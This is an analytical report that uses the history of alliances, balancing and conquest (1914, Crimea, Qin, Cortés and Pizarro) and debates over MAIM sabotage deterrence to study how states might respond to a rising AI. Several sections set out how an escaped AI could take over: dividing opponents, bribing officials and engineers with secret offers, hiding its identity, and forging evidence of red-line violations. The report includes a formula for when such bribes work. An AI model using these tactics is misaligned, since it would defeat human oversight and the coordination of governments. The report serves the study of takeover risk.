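Neither Serbia nor Russia was about to conquer Austria-Hungary in early July 1914. Austrian leaders feared that Serbia would, over time, encourage the empire's Slavic peoples to break away. Some German generals thought that if war with Russia had to come, it should come before Russia finished rearming. The fear of losing an ally explains why Germany would have come to Austria-Hungary's rescue once Russia attacked it, but it explains less well why Germany encouraged the step that made a Russian attack likely.

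In *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, Christensen and Snyder replied to Tierney that they had tried to explain why European wars spread across the continent, not why the wars began, and that they had never claimed that tight alliances leave states unable to choose. This theory is more modest than the one Tierney attacked. Russia's hurried invasion of East Prussia supports it, but Germany's behaviour supports it less, because its war plan required an attack on France in any war with Russia.

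### How the Ottomans drew Britain into the Crimean War

*How to Entrap Your Protector* presents the Crimean War as a clearer case of entrapment. In 1853 Russia demanded a treaty that would have let it act as protector of the Ottoman Empire's 12 million Orthodox Christians, about a third of the population. When the Ottomans refused, Russian troops occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, in what is now Romania.

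Britain had declared an interest in the Ottoman Empire's "integrity and independence" without ever saying what it would fight for. Its real concern was keeping the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean out of Russian hands. It had not gone to war when the Ottomans lost control of Serbia, Greece or Egypt, and no treaty obliged it to help them.

The Ottoman council concluded that fighting Russia without help from other great powers would be dangerous. The foreign minister, Mustafa Reshid Pasha, proposed luring them into the war. In the autumn of 1853 the Ottomans declared war, and they began fighting on the Danube one day after a British squadron had entered the Dardanelles. They then opened a second front in the Caucasus and sent supplies there by sea, against British advice. In November the Russian navy attacked Ottoman ships at Sinope and killed about 4,000 of the 4,200 sailors.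 Britain sent its fleet into the Black Sea in January 1854, and Russia treated this as an act of war.

Queen Victoria complained that Britain was accepting "all the risks of a European war" without imposing any conditions on the Ottomans. *How to Entrap Your Protector* concludes that a weaker state is likely to succeed in entrapping its protector when the protector's commitment has no clear limit and the weaker state has something, like the Ottomans' straits, that matters in the protector's rivalry with other powers.

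Records of the Ottoman council's debates are unusually good evidence of what the weaker ally intended. Some of the council would have fought without Britain. The clerics expected God to give the empire victory, and the war minister, Mehmed Ali, wanted to make a show of resistance and then settle with Russia alone. Britain also had its own reasons to fight, after two decades of competing with Russia for influence across Asia. Still, it was probably entrapped, since it would not otherwise have gone to war over the Russian demand that it fought about. It was not chain-ganged, because losing the Ottoman Empire would have weakened Britain without ruining it.

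### American disputes since 1948

Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015) examines every American military conflict from 1948, when the United States signed its first peacetime alliance, to 2010. The data contain 188 militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. Beckley found some sign that an alliance had drawn the United States into 18 of them, or about one in ten. These 18 disputes belonged to five conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo.

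Beckley thought the evidence was mixed even in these five cases. American leaders had other reasons to act, limited their support, or listened to allies who urged restraint. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating and seven in which it broke a commitment or held an ally back. When the United States fought alongside allies, they usually shared interests, and the Americans were often the ones persuading reluctant partners.

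In *Article Review 52*, a review of Beckley's study, Jennifer Lind (2016) objects that his definition leaves out some entanglement. He counted a case only if an alliance made American leaders depart from the national interest, but alliances can change what leaders take the national interest to be. American planners argued that they had to fight in Vietnam to keep the trust of Japan and the NATO countries, although those allies wanted them to stay out. Beckley calls this self-entrapment, but Lind calls it entanglement because without the alliances the planners would not have had to worry about keeping allies' trust.

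Lind adds that Beckley did not examine the other 170 disputes as closely. They include the Korean War and the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. In 1950 the National Security Council argued that failing to respond in Korea would gravely damage American efforts to maintain alliances. If these disputes belong on the list of entanglements, it contains the worst American wars of the Cold War and the crises that came closest to nuclear war, so a count of disputes greatly understates the danger. Lind's examples show that leaders talked about credibility, but they do not show that leaders would have stayed out if they had no allies. President Truman might well have fought in Korea anyway to stop the spread of communism.

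Part of this disagreement is about words. Tongfi Kim's article *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) distinguishes entrapment from entanglement, which other writers often treat as the same thing. In Lind's summary, entrapment is the kind of entanglement in which an ally's own hawkish behaviour drags a state into war. Kim argues that entrapment is rare because states expect the problem and write their treaties accordingly.

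Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) used the same distinction in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, their review of the research for RAND, an American think tank. They concluded that entanglement had contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and in two Taiwan Strait crises, though it was never the only cause. They found that scholars had not identified any war in which the United States fought to defend an ally emboldened by American promises.

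None of the American cases is chain-ganging in Christensen and Snyder's sense, because no ally's defeat would have ruined the United States. South Vietnam fell in 1975, and the United States remained a superpower. Beckley's figure of one in ten is therefore an estimate of how often reputation and shared habits draw in a country that could safely have stayed out. His cases also come mostly from the Cold War, when Waltz and Glenn Snyder would both have expected allies to have little influence over a superpower. Great powers of similar strength, such as those of 1914, might drag one another into wars much more often.

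### Wars that alliances prevent

Beckley's data include only conflicts in which the United States took part, so they mostly leave out wars that an alliance prevented. Jeremy Pressman's *Warring Friends* (2008) examines allies' attempts to restrain one another. It covers six episodes in which the United States tried to restrain Israel. The United States succeeded in three, in 1973, in 1977 and during the Gulf War of 1991, but failed to prevent Israel's attack in 1967 and its invasion of Lebanon in 1982. Six episodes from one unusual alliance cannot give a general success rate, but they show that even a much stronger ally often fails. Priebe and colleagues also found mixed results when the United States used military and economic aid as a means of restraint.

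Alliances can also deter attacks. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds maintains a dataset of alliance treaties and the obligations in each. She reports that defence pacts make the United States more likely to join a war that involves an ally, but make such a war less likely to happen. Whether pacts lead the United States to fight more or less often depends on which effect is larger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without a pact there is a 10 per cent chance that someone attacks a country, and a 20 per cent chance that the United States then joins in. The overall chance that it goes to war is 2 per cent. If a pact raises the chance of joining in to 80 per cent, the chance of an attack has to fall below 2.5 per cent for the pact to make the United States less likely to go to war.

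In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Leeds found that disputes were less likely when other states had promised to defend the potential target, and more likely when they had promised to join the potential attacker or stay neutral. Priebe and colleagues likewise report that states in conditional alliances have generally been less likely to start conflicts. These are correlations, and governments do not choose their allies at random. Treaties will look more peaceful than they are if governments prefer cautious allies, and more dangerous than they are if governments mostly form alliances where they already expect trouble.

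### Chains and shared interests

The evidence contains very few convincing examples of chain-ganging. France and Russia in 1914 come closest, but Germany declared war on both that August, so neither needed an alliance to bring it into the war. The alliance had more influence on how they prepared and fought, including Russia's early offensive. French support also made it easier for Russia to stand firm over Serbia.

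Allies fight together much more often because of shared interests than because of chain-ganging, although two world wars and a handful of smaller cases are too few to measure the difference. When chain-ganging does occur, it seems more often to make a war larger or earlier than to draw in a state that had nothing at stake.

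## How often coalitions fail, and how a rising power keeps opponents apart

Coalitions contained Louis XIV, beat Napoleon, and eventually defeated Germany in both world wars. If coalitions usually stop states that try to dominate their neighbours, buck-passing only delays the coalition's victory and adds to its losses. But these cases are all European, and researchers who looked elsewhere found that the rising power often won.

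### The record outside modern Europe

Jack Levy summarises the core claim of balance-of-power theory as being that no state comes to dominate a system of several states, because the threat of domination makes the other leading states balance against it. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, point out that the evidence for this comes almost entirely from modern European history and the global politics that followed. They collected eight studies of other systems, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states, ancient India, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They wanted to know whether threatened states there mostly balanced, and whether power usually stayed divided.

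Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) reported in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* that cases from outside Europe, covering more than 2,000 years, contradict any theory that predicts a tendency towards balance. Threatened states left others to oppose the rising state, could not tell which neighbour was the most dangerous, or failed to copy the reforms that had made the rising state strong.

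Assyria's neighbours sometimes balanced against it. In 853 BCE about a dozen kings joined forces at Qarqar, in Syria, and seem to have checked the Assyrian advance for some years. In the 730s Damascus and Israel tried to draw Judah into another coalition. According to the Bible, King Ahaz of Judah paid Assyria to attack them instead. Assyria conquered Damascus and then Israel within about a dozen years, and in 701 it invaded Judah.

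Balancing against one power can also help another dominate. Around 201 BCE Rhodes and Pergamum, two of the smaller Greek states, asked Rome for help against Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon, and by 146 BCE it controlled Greece.

Eight cases that the editors chose cannot show how often balancing fails in general, and dominance did not always last. A coalition of Babylonians and Medes destroyed the Assyrian capital in 612 BCE. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), a review essay on four books about the subject, concludes that the strong versions of the theory cannot survive the evidence, although there is a case for keeping a weak one. A weak version would offer little comfort about a rising AI, because if lock-in is possible, a coalition that forms a century late would not help.

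Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, find that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided forming alliances against one another, but consistently armed themselves and imitated their rivals' military advances. This may be because arming, unlike an alliance, does not depend on another state keeping its promises. Responding to a rising AI this way could be dangerous, because a government that builds an equally capable AI of its own may be unable to control that one either.

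### Strong armies and strong navies

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) compares the coalitions that great powers formed over five centuries on the European continent and in the wider world of oceans and trade. Great powers frequently formed coalitions against the leading power on the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. As naval power became more concentrated in one state, the coalitions against it became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with the leader than against it.

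Levy and Thompson explain this by the different aims of land and sea powers. A state with the largest army can take its neighbours' territory, while a leading sea power, such as nineteenth-century Britain, is more interested in access to markets. In an earlier paper, they write that European great powers opposed land powers that came close to dominating the continent but not weaker leaders. Few states in the past two centuries came that close, so Parent and Rosato's finding contradicts this less than it seems to. Levy and Thompson also warn that the arrangements behind these patterns are probably peculiar to the past five centuries, so the patterns should be applied to AI with caution.

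By inference, a rising AI would at first resemble a sea power. It would reach most countries as a paid service, with no army on anyone's border. The more capable it became, the more companies would build their products on it, much as states aligned with the leading naval power. But a sea power could not easily occupy a continental state, whereas an AI already running inside a ministry would not need to cross a border.

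The political scientist Stephen Walt argues that states balance against threats rather than power alone. He judges how threatening a state is by its total power, its nearness, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. A rising AI could score high on the first three and still seem harmless, because people would judge its intentions by its behaviour as a product. They might treat it as a sea power until it seized something, and by then it could be as dangerous as a land power.

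### How Qin defeated six rivals

For several centuries ancient China was a system of competing states much like early modern Europe, with frequent wars, shifting alliances and no common ruler. In 221 BCE one of these states, Qin, conquered the last of its rivals. Victoria Tin-bor Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, argues that theorists should not treat this as an exception. In her view, two forces protect the targets of a would-be conqueror: they can form alliances, and conquest becomes harder the further an army marches from home. A conqueror can overcome both by dividing its opponents, using deceit and brutality, and reforming its own state so that it can fund the next war from conquered land.

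Hui's *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005) applies this to Qin. The best-known episodes come from Sima Qian, a historian who wrote more than a century after the conquest. His casualty figures are probably exaggerated and some of the speeches look invented, but the sequence of wars is well established.

In the early fourth century BCE Qin was weaker than its eastern neighbour Wei, so it was not yet the obvious danger. From 356 the minister Shang Yang reorganised Qin, registering households for tax and conscription, placing appointed officials in charge of districts, and giving soldiers land and rank for the enemies they killed. After Wei had exhausted itself fighting the state of Qi, Qin attacked Wei. Shang Yang invited the opposing commander, an old acquaintance, to peace talks and took him prisoner.

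In 318 BC five states marched on Qin together, but two of them did little of the fighting and Qin defeated the rest. Qin's diplomats then tried to break up the alliances against it. In 313 its envoy Zhang Yi promised Chu, the large southern state, 600 *li* of territory (about 250 kilometres) if it broke with Qi. Once Chu had done so, he claimed to have offered only six *li*. Chu angrily attacked Qin without Qi's help, and lost an army and more land. In 299 the same king of Chu accepted an invitation to negotiate with Qin, which held him captive until he died.

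The other states balanced effectively once, but against Qi rather than Qin. After Qi annexed a smaller neighbour in 286, five states, including Qin, invaded and permanently weakened it. This removed the state best able to lead a coalition against Qin.

From about 268 Qin followed the advice of another minister, Fan Ju, to befriend distant states while attacking near ones. Its neighbours lost territory, while distant states had reason to think the war was not about them. When Qin was besieging Zhao's army at Changping in 260, Zhao asked Qi for grain. An adviser told Qi's king that Zhao protected Qi as lips protect teeth, but the king refused. Zhao's army surrendered and Qin killed most of it. States that gave up land for peace fared no better. An adviser in Wei compared this to carrying firewood to put out a fire, since each grant made Qin stronger.

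Resistance could still work. Wei and Chu saved Zhao's capital in 257, and ten years later a general from Wei led five states to a victory over Qin. Qin responded by paying people to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and the king of Wei dismissed him. It also bribed ministers in other courts. Between 230 and 221 Qin conquered Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and finally Qi, which had stayed out of the wars for about forty years and surrendered almost without fighting.

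Arithmetic shows why the later conquests were easier. Suppose a rising power has a strength of 10 and each of six rivals has a strength of 4. A coalition wins if it is stronger than the rising power. The rising power gains 2 units from each rival it conquers.

| Rivals left | Strength of the rising power | Combined strength of the rivals | Rivals needed for a winning coalition | Rivals it must keep out of the coalition |
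|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 24 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | Not possible | 0 |

At the start, the rising power has to keep four rivals out of a coalition against it, by bribing each one or making it a believable promise. After two conquests it has to keep out only one. The third conquest is the point of lock-in, because no coalition can win after it, even though half the rivals are still independent. If conquest added nothing to the rising power's strength, the three remaining rivals could still beat it by uniting.

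Hui traces part of the contrast with Europe to how rulers raised soldiers and money. Early modern European rulers often hired mercenaries, borrowed from financiers and sold public offices. This was easier in the short run than building an administration, but it left them less able to turn conquests into strength. If she is right, Europe's states owed their survival partly to their enemies' poor finances as well as their own alliances.

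### Joining the stronger side for profit

Some of Qin's rivals wanted to be spared, and others wanted a share of the spoils. Schweller criticises Walt and others for defining bandwagoning as giving in to a threat. He argues that states balance to avoid losing what they have and bandwagon to gain what they want, so a state may join the stronger side without being in any danger. He calls some of this bandwagoning "predatory buck-passing", in which a state rides free on another's aggression, as Italy did when it entered the Second World War in June 1940, with France already collapsing.

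Weak governments may side with a rising power because of threats at home. The political scientist Steven David argues that leaders in fragile states are often more afraid of rebels or rival politicians than of foreign powers, and that they will ally with a hostile power to defeat these enemies. Deborah Larson thinks that siding with a strong state can help a weak regime stay in office.

Walt studied alliances in the Middle East and found little support for the idea that states choose allies in return for economic or military aid, which suggests a limit to what a rising power can buy. Aid seems to work best on a government that already has a reason to accept the donor. A rising power should therefore look for recipients with another enemy, as Assyria found in Judah.

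### Free riders and divided states

Schweller's later book *Unanswered Threats* (2006) instead attributes states' failure to balance (underbalancing) to politics inside the threatened state. Balancing requires taxes, soldiers and risk, and leaders may be unable to agree on them. He considers whether the elite agrees that there is a threat and is united enough to act, whether society is cohesive, and whether the government is likely to lose power if it asks for sacrifices. A divided state may respond weakly even if it knows that nobody else will help.

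France in the 1930s is a good example, because its left and right distrusted each other so deeply that some conservatives feared the socialist leader Léon Blum more than Hitler. Robert Kaufman made the related argument that democracies balance slowly because of the constraints on their governments. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were unclear before Munich and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939.

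A state may do too little because it is free riding or because it is divided at home, and the two kinds of state should respond differently to what their allies do. A free rider spends less when its allies spend more, and makes up some of the shortfall when they weaken. A divided state stays weak whatever its allies do, and improves after an election, a change of government or a political settlement. In the records, officials who are passing the buck discuss how long their allies can hold out, while divided officials argue about whether the threat is real and who should pay.

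By this test Britain was mainly a free rider, because it promised more troops in 1939 when it lost confidence in France. France is harder to classify. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, France had a caretaker government and an election less than two months away, which points to division. But its foreign minister asked Britain to take the lead, which points to buck-passing. Both explanations may apply, since a weak government may pass the buck because it cannot persuade its own citizens to bear the burden.

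Qin's bribes make the distinction even harder to draw. Qi stayed out of the wars partly because its king hoped to be left alone and partly because his chief minister was taking Qin's money. A rising power can therefore create the divisions within a state that Schweller describes, so they are poor evidence of what the state would have done on its own.

### Offers from a rising AI

An AI that needed time could copy Qin's method by making separate offers to those able to stop it. It could offer a government military plans or help against a foreign enemy, a company a profitable discovery, and an engineer money or a medical treatment for a sick relative. It would need to win over only enough of them to leave the rest too weak to stop it. This is an inference from the history of states.

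An obvious objection is that nobody should believe such offers. An AI that had gained a decisive strategic advantage would have no need to keep its promises, and its former partners could not punish it. But an actor may accept a promise it mostly doubts. Let p be the chance that the AI pays and V the value of the payment. C is what the actor saves by not opposing the AI, d is how much its opposition would lower the AI's chance of winning, and L is its loss if the AI wins. It accepts if

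p × V + C > d × L.

Suppose a small ministry would lose 1,000 units if the AI won, but could lower the AI's chance of winning by only one percentage point. Opposing the AI is worth 10 units to the ministry and costs 5, so without an offer it joins the opposition. If the AI offers it 200 units to stay out, and the ministry sees a 10 per cent chance that the offer is honest, the offer is worth 20 units and the ministry stays out. A developer with the same amount at stake might be able to lower the AI's chance of winning by 50 points at a cost of 100. Its opposition would be worth 500 units, so the same offer would be far too small to change its mind.

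Doubt about the AI's promises therefore protects best when the AI tries to bribe an actor that could stop it alone. It protects less well when many actors have to cooperate, because each can reason that its own refusal will hardly matter. It does not help when the AI pays in advance, because the actor then has no need to trust it. If Sima Qian's account is accurate, Zhang Yi's second success with the king of Chu also suggests that some rulers keep negotiating with a power that has already cheated them.

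Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments. This might help a coalition more than the AI, since each government would have less reason to fear being the only one to honour an agreement if the others could prove they were keeping it. It might also make the AI's own offers more credible, if the AI could show that it had given up the power to go back on them. However, it is hard to see how people could check this in a system that few of them understand.

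A more practical difficulty for the AI is keeping its offers secret. Any recipient can report an offer, and the report would give the opponents the kind of evidence they lack. If each recipient has a 10 per cent chance of reporting, the AI has a 35 per cent chance of making ten offers undetected and a 12 per cent chance of making twenty. A private offer also removes the usual excuse for waiting, because a recipient who believes nobody else knows cannot expect anyone else to raise the alarm.

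The AI could reduce this risk by hiding what it was. A contractor paid an ordinary fee to install computers may not know who the client is. The AI might also approach people who would not want to go to the police. These methods would work better for obtaining small services than for persuading a government to stand aside, which would involve many officials and probably take months.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

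In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that a small actor can defeat much larger ones. He noted that the European conquerors had a tiny share of the world's resources, weapons that were better but not overwhelmingly so, and little knowledge of the places they attacked. He concluded that a takeover by an AI with modest advantages is less implausible than people often suppose.

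Local divisions were important in three European conquests of the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, first fought him and then joined him, and most of the army that took the Aztec capital in 1521 was indigenous. Francisco Pizarro reached Peru with fewer than 200 men just as a civil war between two Inca brothers was ending. He captured the winner, Atahualpa, in 1532 and gained allies among the peoples the Incas had conquered. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, with help at Goa from a local privateer.

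Tlaxcala saw the Aztecs as the dominant power and the Spaniards as a useful ally against them. Rhodes and Pergamum had earlier seen Rome as a useful ally too. A government that feared a rival state more than an AI could make the same mistake, and the AI would have good reason to encourage it.

Critics of the essay pointed to disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed an Aztec emperor and much of the population, and an epidemic may have helped start the Inca civil war. Kokotajlo partly accepted this and added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. Afonso is his best answer to the critics, because the Portuguese brought no comparable epidemic to Asia. But Afonso seized ports and left the great land empires alone, so his success shows only that a small force can control trade.

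The analogy has other weaknesses. The conquerors could retreat to ships and expect reinforcements from a homeland their enemies could not reach, whereas an AI depends, at least at first, on electricity and machines that its opponents own. The Aztecs and Incas knew nothing of each other's experience, while modern governments can exchange warnings in minutes. On the other hand, an AI could copy itself and negotiate with thousands of people at once, which the Spaniards could not do.

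Tlaxcala's later history is a poor guide to how an AI would treat its partners. The Spaniards gave the Tlaxcalans privileges that lasted for generations, partly because a few thousand colonists needed local soldiers and officials to govern Mexico. An AI that could do such work itself would have much less reason to reward its partners.

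## Which states would confront a rising AI

An AI could more easily keep its opponents apart if some governments were already inclined to wait. Christensen and Snyder argued that states tend to wait when they believe defences are strong, and to ally too tightly when they believe conquest would be quick. Beliefs about how fast AI will improve and how easily people could contain it might affect governments in the same way, though this is an inference, since Christensen and Snyder wrote about armies.

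### Gradual progress and sudden dominance

A government that expects AI to improve gradually also expects a warning before it becomes dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why gradual progress is less alarming when the leader is a state: other states can build similar systems and stay roughly level, or interfere before the leader is out of reach. A government could think about a rising AI in much the same way, expecting trouble to appear first in one company's data centres and leave time to help if the engineers there failed. Waiting would then seem safe, as it did to Stalin while he trusted in French defences.

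Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in capability and could undermine nuclear deterrence. A government that expects such a leap cannot wait to see how other states fare.

These beliefs affect whether a state should help a threatened ally. Suppose an ally is struggling to contain an AI, and Japan must decide whether to send engineers and share secret cyber tools. In this invented example, Japan would give up 20 units by helping and would lose 1,000 if the AI won.

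| What Japan believes | Chance of containment without help | Chance with help | Value of helping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves slowly and is easy to contain | 97% | 98% | 10 | Wait |
| AI improves quickly | 50% | 70% | 200 | Help |
| AI could dominate within days | 3% | 4% | 10 | Wait |

In the last row, Japan stays out because its help would come too late. A government that believes an AI could become dominant very suddenly therefore has little reason to help once one has escaped, but a strong reason to make binding agreements beforehand. For example, a group of states might agree to shut down their largest models as soon as any of them reported an escape. Such a promise would carry the same danger as the alliances of 1914. One member's false alarm could shut down services in every member state, and governments that thought they had only hours would not take the time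 to check it.

But states that believe one actor could suddenly become dominant do not always form alliances. France and Russia feared the same enemy in 1914, while the United States and China fear each other. If each thinks that the first to build superintelligence will dominate the other, each may try to build it first. Tight commitments are more likely between each country and its own allies than between the two countries.

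Christensen and Snyder's theory predicts neither buck-passing nor chain-ganging in a system of two great powers. The United States and China are far ahead of other states in AI, so that prediction applies to their contest with each other. If the rising power were an AI, however, both would be potential balancers, along with many other states, and each could hope that another would deal with it.

### Why other states look to the host

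Suppose an AI developed in California starts copying itself onto rented machines in Oregon. The American government can enter the data centre and give orders to the company, which German officials cannot do, and it can find out much sooner what has happened. If the Americans contain the AI, Germany is as safe as if it had helped. If Germany acted on American soil without permission, it would cause a diplomatic crisis and might hinder the people trying to contain the AI.

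Other states would most naturally pass the buck to the host state. In waiting games where some actors would lose more by acting than others, it is usually best for the one that would lose least to act, and among states that is probably the host. But a host that fears falling behind a rival may think it has more to lose by acting.

It may also be unclear which state is the host. The developer could be American, the data centre Norwegian and the customer who started the program Brazilian. Each government could reasonably say that another was responsible. Waiting games suggest that such doubt causes delay even when everybody wants the problem solved.

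VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions a small example of the division between host and victim. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia could secure its portal but had no direct control over the company that built the agent. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, other states might be relying on a host that did not know there was a problem.

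### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

States might also refuse to leave the matter to the host. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without being destroyed in return.

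According to the argument, a state close to superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would have reason to stop the project. They could covertly degrade its training runs, attack its computers through the internet or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres and power supply. If every state expected this, none would dare to pursue superintelligence openly.

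In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics, arguing that the means of sabotage already exist. They argue that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links. They recommend an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps announced in advance, so that a rival can see where its actions would lead. They also advise states not to protect their data centres so heavily that others think a bid for dominance has begun.

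Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems research better AI systems without human involvement. They think this could put one state far ahead, and that people would be especially likely to lose control during it. In their view, the deterrent need only last some years, until states can agree on inspections.

### What critics say about the threat

Some objections concern whether states could detect a bid for superintelligence in time. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that governments would find it harder to follow one another's progress than the proposal assumes. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any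 race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without their proposal, and that inspections would reduce them. This is a fair reply about a race, but the difficulty remains because states have not agreed to inspections and would have to rely on spies until they did.

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, examines what the threat would need to work. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. They reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if it were faster. Nobody has observed an intelligence recursion, so both positions rest on forecasts.

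Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the proposal lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage is meant to stop a project in advance, so it does not depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who did it. They also note that the United States deters attacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would trigger a response. But the saboteur's identity still matters, because the victim may blame the wrong country and strike back at it.

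Rehman and colleagues raise a harder problem with threats of sabotage. A state that complies gives up its project, and a state that refuses loses its project to sabotage. If the two losses are about equal, the threat gives the state no reason to comply.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should aim their threats at especially dangerous methods. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful intelligence recursion would be worth 100 units to a government and that rivals would sabotage it successfully 70 per cent of the time. An attempt is then worth 30 units on average, so the government will still try if its only alternative is to give up AI. If its rivals would tolerate a slower project worth 40 units, it does better to choose that. The threat therefore works best when it leaves the other side a worthwhile alternative. It also requires a high chance of successful sabotage, above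 60 per cent in this example.

A state could lower that chance by spending heavily to protect its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this spending would slow the state's research and reveal its intentions. Those drawbacks might deter a cautious government, but would be much less likely to deter one that saw the race as a matter of survival.

### Who would pay, and who might be drawn in

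The proposal covers how states could threaten one another in more detail than how they would divide the expense and risk. Spying on a rival's laboratories and preparing cyberattacks are expensive, and a state that carries out a strike risks retaliation. If China stopped a dangerous American project, India and Brazil would be safer without spending money or risking retaliation themselves. The arguments below about who would act are inferences from the collective-goods models.

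Sabotage is mostly a best-shot good, meaning that one successful act is enough, so states are tempted to wait for others to act. Secrecy could make them more likely to wait. If a training run keeps failing for unknown reasons, other governments may assume that someone is already sabotaging it, even if the cause is a faulty cooling system.

The state most willing to confront a rising AI may not be the one others would choose. A country with no advanced AI of its own can sabotage a rival's without risking the same in return. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

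Having many possible saboteurs also makes a mistake more likely. Rendall and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for when the least cautious developer determines the result for everyone, and the same problem applies to sabotage. If each of five states had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that a harmless project had crossed a red line, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them would make this mistake. States might then overreact to a harmless project as well as do too little about a real danger.

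A strike could draw in the target's allies. If China bombed an American data centre, the United States could ask its NATO allies for help under a treaty that treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. Those allies might have feared the project as much as China did. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a state's allies to be gravely concerned if it began an intelligence recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too. Germany could then be drawn into defending a project that it had privately asked Washington to stop, which would be entrapment.

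Japan would face a different risk if the United States struck first, because China might retaliate against American bases on Japanese territory. Chain-ganging would be more likely if Japan believed that the side ahead in AI would soon dominate the other. Taiwan makes these dangers worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

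The proposal is also of limited use once an AI has escaped. States can threaten a government into stopping a project, but that threat does not deter an AI that no longer obeys the government. Bombing one data centre would not remove copies held elsewhere, though unfortified data centres would be easier to disable if the host lost control of one. The AI might also set its opponents against each other by forging evidence that one of them had crossed a red line.

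### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman see the danger of such attacks as a reason for states not to race. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and want above all to survive. If so, they argue, racing could lead to war, a loss of control, or the concentration of power in the few people who controlled the system, which would threaten democracy even in the winning country.

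*The Manhattan Trap* calls the resulting situation a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs, based on the paper's numbers.

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
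| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone. With these payoffs, a state would do better to hold back even against a racing rival, which contradicts their definition, so this report swaps the two numbers.

If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is more than one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

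The result depends heavily on the numbers. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to put the chance at more than 50 per cent. If restraint were still worth 10 but a state that held back alone lost 71 units, the required chance would be 90 per cent. Governments that think being overtaken is far worse than racing together will therefore demand much more evidence. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this problem with a state that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build it otherwise. If the state considers a rival's victory as bad as a loss of control, it will go ahead.

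Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections. They cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's finding that arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. They argue that a superintelligence project should be easier to inspect than most AI, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and would not yet be part of the economy. States could also keep the project's computers separate from those that run military systems. They acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

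None of those conditions holds for an AI that has already spread. It could run on ordinary machines alongside hospital records and military software. To prove to China that it had deleted every copy, the United States might have to open computers that it would never let a foreign inspector see.

### When a moratorium serves both states

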